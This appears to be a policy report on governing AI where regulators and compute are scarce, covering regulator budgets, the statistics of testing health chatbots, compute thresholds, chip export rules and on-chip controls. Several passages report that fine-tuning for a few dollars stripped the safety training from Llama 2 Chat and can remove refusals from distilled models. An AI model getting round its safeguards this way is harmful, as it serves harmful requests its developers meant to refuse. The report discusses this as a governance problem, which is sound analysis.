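A government with legal powers over a deployer also needs staff to use them. In a World Bank survey, 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Regulators everywhere have reasons to ask for more money, so that would not explain a gap this wide.

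Laws are more common than effective enforcement. Almost all of the 121 economies in one World Bank database have a data protection law, and 43 require organisations to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them. But when the World Bank assessed 53 economies against a minimum set of good practices, every income group fell short on implementation and enforcement. An Alan Turing Institute study found that even in Britain, regulators in several sectors lacked AI skills and did not coordinate well.

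Poor countries can share some of the cost. The World Bank suggests one team of AI specialists for all of a country's regulators, since a health regulator and a bank regulator are unlikely to be able to afford one each. Regulators can also work across borders, as the Australian and British authorities did when they jointly investigated Clearview. They can also set up a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. This teaches officials how the systems work, but sandboxes for financial technology have cost from $25,000 to more than $1 million to run, and they can take staff away from ordinary inspections.

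### Testing and reporting without the provider's help

Without the developer's help, a health ministry can test an AI system before buying it. The tests should use local questions, languages and equipment. A government can also set conditions for its suppliers. American guidance from 2025 requires federal agencies that buy "high-impact" AI to assess its effects continuously, keep humans in charge and let people appeal. Trade agreements can restrict such conditions, because more of them now limit governments' right to demand source code. The World Bank advises negotiators to exempt government purchases from these limits.

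How much a test can prove depends on its size. If none of the test questions produces a dangerous answer, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of test questions

Testing can rule out bad tools, but it cannot find every fault in a good one. After a perfect result on 150 questions, the number in HelpMum's test, a tool's true error rate could still be as high as 2 percent. In the district with 100,000 questions a month, that could mean 2,000 dangerous answers. A perfect result on 3,000 questions would lower the limit to 0.1 percent, or 100 dangerous answers a month.

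Staff have to report the rest, and many errors will go unreported:

reports = questions × error rate × share noticed × share reported

If the error rate is 0.1 percent, and staff notice one error in five and report a quarter of those, the district would produce five reports a month. A single clinic would send one every four months, too few to spot a pattern. A national register covering 500 such clinics would receive about 125 a month, enough to show that the same medicine keeps coming up.

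Patients and citizens need a way to report errors too. The World Bank describes a government system that denied a 67-year-old widow subsidised food because it confused her late husband with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of similar cases. A complaints office that counted rejected claims by cause might have found these errors sooner.

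For offline devices, the ministry also needs a list of which clinic has which version of the model. If a fault appears in one version, staff can then phone the clinics that have that version, tell them to stop using the device for the affected questions, and send a corrected copy on a memory card with the next delivery of medicines.

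## Rules based on computing power, and what they assume

*Compute governance* means regulating AI through the chips it runs on, the data centres that house them and the companies that rent them out. This is easier to apply to training a leading model, which takes thousands of scarce chips in one place for weeks, than to running a small model on a phone, which leaves almost no physical trace.

### The case for regulating chips

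Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the founding argument for rules based on computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 researchers, several of them at OpenAI, did not all support every proposal in the paper.

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, and the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Skill is hard to measure, and skilled people have civil liberties. Chips are physical objects, and only one user can occupy a chip at a time.

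Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute-based rules on four properties of compute. Large clusters are detectable because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 MW, excluding cooling, and only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 MW in 2023. Owners can cut off a user's access to chips. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. Supply is concentrated in a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

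Sastry and colleagues want rules on training as well as use, because they expect rules on use alone to miss some of the worst cases. Running one copy of a model takes little compute, so no regulator could find every computer that runs it, especially if the model has been stolen. A single use can also do enormous harm, for example if a model designs a dangerous virus.

They concede that compute rules don't cover small deployments well. They also recommend exempting consumer hardware entirely, partly because monitoring ordinary people's computing would threaten their privacy.

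### Training thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, though the developer can contest this. Gomes adds that the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count training above 10^23 FLOPs as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them and respect copyright, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. These rules have applied since August 2025.

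In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOPs, or above 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the country has no comprehensive federal AI law.

The table converts these thresholds into numbers of machines. It assumes that an H100 achieves 30 percent of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second, the figure Sastry and colleagues use, and draws 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Renting an H100 costs $2.74 an hour.

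| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOPs | EU sign of a general-purpose model | 43 | 0.07 MW | $0.26 million |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOPs | Model planned in the Brazil and Mexico study | 1,300 | 2.2 MW | $7.7 million |
| 10^25 FLOPs | EU presumption of systemic risk | 4,330 | 7.3 MW | $26 million |
| 10^26 FLOPs | Former American reporting threshold | 43,300 | 73 MW | $256 million |

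Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough computing power for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. However, the inputs in their footnote are for a training run the size of GPT-4's, 2 × 10^25 operations, and give a cost of about $520 million for 10^26. At either cost, the American threshold affected only large companies, while a university could afford to cross the EU's lower one.

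A threshold assumes that training compute is a fair proxy for risk. That is roughly true of general-purpose models but much less true of specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Developers can also change a model cheaply after training. Researchers used $200 and one GPU to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and the altered model then complied with most harmful requests. Gomes reports another experiment that did the same with ten examples and less than 20 cents. Under the EU guidelines, someone who alters a model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification is significant, so changes this small fall outside the rules on models.

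### Customer checks by cloud companies

Sastry and colleagues want cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone who rents a great deal of compute, as banks must do with their customers. A cloud company can see who rents its chips, how many and for how long, without looking at the work done on them. It could report unusually large jobs to a regulator and cut off customers who break the rules.

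The 2023 US executive order would have required such checks for foreign customers who rented enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations. Since the order was revoked, most of the pressure to check customers has come from export law. *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), by Trade Compliance Resource Hub, warned cloud companies that they could be liable for a customer's export violation, and advised them in some cases to ask whether the customer planned to send a finished model abroad.

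These checks assume that a dangerous user has to appear as one large customer. For training this is mostly right, since a developer who split a run among five cloud companies would lose most of the benefit of having so many chips. Inference can be split without loss, so a scam network could spread its requests over 50 small accounts without appearing as a large customer.

### Controls inside the chips

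Export licences determine who receives a chip, but the seller loses control of it after delivery. Several proposals would build a control into the chip. Sastry and colleagues describe one that limits how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside a fixed group. If the group held 1,024 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could build efficiently would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOPs, but every chip could still answer requests at full speed. This design could benefit countries short of compute by letting exporters relax controls on chips meant for inference.

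Another proposal is an on-chip licence that a regulator renews from time to time. Without renewal, the chip slows down or stops. A country that imported such chips would depend on a foreign regulator to keep them running, so it would lose much of the independence that a domestic data centre is supposed to bring. Hackers might also find a way to trigger the shutdown. Sastry and colleagues call these mechanisms highly speculative and would reserve remote shutdown for cases where the expected harm is extremely high.

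A location check is less drastic. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. At the speed of signals in fibre, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor or Jakarta but not in Shenzhen. This would help against smuggling, but only for chips that have the feature, which millions already in use lack.

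A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. An engineer in Shenzhen can log in to a server in Johor, and the location check will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia.

### American export rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules in October 2023, October 2024 and December 2024, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

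In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the controls to nearly the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and most others, including Kenya, Brazil and Mexico, were limited to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs each. It also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

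Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, the month exporters would have had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The older controls stayed in place. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China still need a licence wherever they take delivery, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

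Meanwhile, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, relaxed the office's review of licence applications for direct sales of certain chips to China. Its conditions require the buyer to screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, an independent laboratory to test each shipment, and the applicant to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

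For nearly twenty years, the Commerce Department had held that selling cloud computing is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate such access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

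BIS did not wait for the Senate, and its rule of 19 November 2026 controls the chips instead of the rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies when an existing data centre later takes on such customers. Operators that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence, or they risk restrictions on future exports. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

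"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that work as one are counted together. With computing power just under the limit, Chinese customers could train a model that requires 3 × 10^24 FLOPs in about five months. Based on Bahi's estimate for a short chat answer, they could also serve about 90 million answers a day.

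The rule formally removes most of the tier system, including the control on model parameters. It restores licence requirements for three groups of countries, including China, Armenia and Bahrain. It also adds them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips could be re-exported from there. In those five countries, sales to buyers with American headquarters don't need a licence, though the exporter has to report them, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than the Brazilian government can.

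### Training where power and chips are scarce

A 100 MW site could hold about 59,000 H100s and reach 10^26 FLOPs in a little over two months. In a country with a grid the size of Rwanda's or Kenya's, the government would be certain to notice it. The operator would have to negotiate for power lines and land long before any chips arrived, and few other places in the region could host the site if the government refused. In the United States, the same site would make up 0.2 percent of data-centre capacity.

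Training runs are much harder to detect at lower compute thresholds. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOPs needs 7.3 MW, and spreading it over 150 days cuts that to 4.4 MW. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* uses 10 MW as the point above which an urban site in Brazil or Mexico typically needs its own substation. A developer could therefore cross the EU's higher threshold without drawing enough power to attract a grid operator's attention. The chip purchase would be easier to spot, since 4,330 H100s cost about $170 million with their servers and come from very few suppliers.

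Large training sites are easiest to detect in countries with few data centres, such as Rwanda, where nobody has proposed training a leading model. In China, the country that most worries American officials, a 73 MW site would be hard to pick out among 28 GW of data centres. The controls on China depend on withholding chips. This has kept computing power scarce there, but it did not stop DeepSeek from training its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first American rules.

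Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. Sastry and colleagues note that a given level of ability takes less compute every year, though they expected the most advanced level to take more. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOPs now would need 10^25 in about two years and 10^23 in a little over six. Cheaper chips also allow more ordinary projects to exceed the threshold, so one that nobody revises will eventually miss some capable models and burden some harmless ones.

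### The plans for Brazil and Mexico

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models* examines a model about the size of DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers consider good enough for schools, courts and public offices, though well short of the leading models. Training it would take 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is 30 percent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 30 times the EU's lower threshold. The paper compares training plans that use either H100 chips or older A100s and last 90 or 150 days.

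The researchers divide the total operations by the training time and by each chip's useful speed:

GPUs = total FLOPs ÷ (training time in seconds × peak FLOPs per second × 0.552)

The 90-day plan needs about 350 H100s or 2,240 A100s, with peak power between 0.4 and 1.5 MW. (The study's text gives 350 as the figure for the 150-day plan, but its formula yields about 210 for that plan.) All the plans fit easily within the old limit of 50,000 GPUs and the 10 MW ceiling. The researchers therefore recommend training for longer to make up for having fewer chips.

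The H100 estimate is probably too low. The study assumes that an H100 delivers 55 percent of its peak low-precision speed, or about 1.1 quadrillion operations a second. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3, which works out to about 0.3 quadrillion operations a second per GPU. At that rate, the 90-day plan would need about 1,300 GPUs. These GPUs and their servers would cost about $52 million, equal to the spending ceiling the researchers set for the project, instead of the $14 million they calculated.

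Even 1,300 GPUs are less than 3 percent of the old limit, so no rule based on size would have affected the project. But the November rule applies by destination, so a Brazilian public agency now needs a licence to buy any number of the chips, while a Mexican one does not. The rule was meant to stop chips reaching China, but it also creates an obstacle for a modest national model.

### Use on ordinary devices

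Each of the four properties holds for inference only inside large data centres. Most AI compute goes to running models (80 to 90 percent, by Nvidia's estimate). Much of this happens on the servers of a few companies, where a government could count and withhold chips as it can for training. But the companies that run hosted models can already read what their users type, so counting their chips adds little oversight of individual users.

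The properties that make computing power possible to regulate mostly disappear outside the data centre. A Raspberry Pi running a language model draws about 10 watts, less than many old light bulbs. The phones and gaming cards that run small models are widely sold. TSMC makes many of their chips too, but a government could restrict those chips only by restricting phones and gaming cards.

Counting the compute used for inference fails in a different way, because harm does not grow with compute. In a day, a gang using a model on a server to write 10,000 scam messages would use about 3.4 kilowatt-hours, an average of 140 watts. A hospital summarising its patients' records could easily use a hundred times as much, so any threshold low enough to catch the gang would also catch the hospital.

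These models were also below the threshold when their developers trained them, or were derived from models that reached it. A narrow tool such as the crop-disease app Nuru needs at most a tiny fraction of 10^23 FLOPs to train. Shortages of power and network access push people towards such models. The more people use them, the larger the share of AI use that falls outside compute rules, though that share is still small because offline language models are rare.

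### Large models, fleets of agents and inherited abilities

Defenders of compute governance can accept all this and still argue that the worst risks come from the most capable models. Those models still need large clusters for training, and often for running too. Even Kimi K3, whose weights are open, needs something close to a data centre to run. A criminal group that wanted to use it would probably have to rent chips, so a cloud company would at least know that someone was renting them.

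Running large numbers of agents takes even more computing power. A task for a coding agent takes about 150 watt-hours, so a million tasks a day would occupy roughly 3,700 H100s around the clock. Someone planning a cyberattack with thousands of agents could not run it from a laptop. The November rule's limit of 760 H100s would still allow about 200,000 such tasks a day. This reply therefore holds for large operations but not where one good answer is enough. Sastry and colleagues themselves give the example of predicting a protein's shape, which takes only a handful of runs.

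The other reply is that small models get many of their abilities from larger ones. If a regulator makes the developer of a large model test it and remove dangerous knowledge before release, smaller models trained on its answers should mostly lack that knowledge too. Small models also trail large ones by several months or more, which gives governments time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues similarly propose using the compute that governments can control to protect people against risks from compute outside that control.

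A small model trained on a large model's outputs inherits its abilities more reliably than its refusals. The small model may learn to write code, but anyone can spend a few dollars to remove its habit of refusing harmful requests. So tests of the large model have to concentrate on what it knows and can do, rather than on what it refuses to do.

The teacher also has to be large enough for the rule to apply. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, then used R1 as the teacher for its smaller Qwen models. Training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The presumption would therefore have missed a model that taught several of the small models people now use. The EU can designate a model on other grounds, but only if officials notice it. A threshold of 10^24 FLOPs would have covered V3, along with any national model of the kind planned for Brazil.

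### Leverage for countries without compute

A country that hosts no large computing clusters can't withhold chips or count training runs. It still has powers over local deployers, and for small models those powers reach further than any rule based on computing power. Prabhakar and colleagues note that dependence on imported hardware and foreign clouds limits what a government can build, inspect or regulate.

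The EU's influence comes largely from its market, since the AI Act covers models sold there wherever the developer trained them. Rwanda has no such market, but its health ministry could benefit from the EU's by buying only from suppliers that hand over the documents they already prepare for European customers. This would take suppliers almost no extra work, but it would not help with models that nobody sells in Europe.

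Where companies do want to build, the government controls the grid connection. In Brazilian and Mexican cities, loads above about 1 MW already tend to require extra permits. A regulator could use the same permits to ask who operates the site, how many AI chips it holds and which companies rent them. A 1 MW threshold would cover clusters as small as about 600 H100s, which is smaller than any that BIS considers significant. Power use alone doesn't show whether a site runs AI or other computing, so the regulator would have to inspect some sites to check the answers.

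Countries affected by the American rules can also argue about the details, since BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Brazil could point out that BIS treats up to about 760 H100s as insignificant when Chinese companies rent them, and ask for the same allowance for a public cluster at home. BIS would presumably answer that it worries about chips leaving Brazil. Brazil could then offer location checks in return for an exemption, an arrangement that would be cheaper for both sides than reviewing each licence.

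Sastry and colleagues discuss larger schemes, including an international registry of AI chips and a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Member countries would share the cost of a big computing cluster, and licensed organisations in each country could run the models trained on it for local users. This would give a country like Kenya access that no single foreign company or government could withdraw. But its licensed organisation would need security good enough to keep spies from stealing the models, which Sastry and colleagues call an extremely hard problem. The project would also concentrate a great deal of power in one institution, and poor countries would have little to bargain with when the members divided up the computing time.
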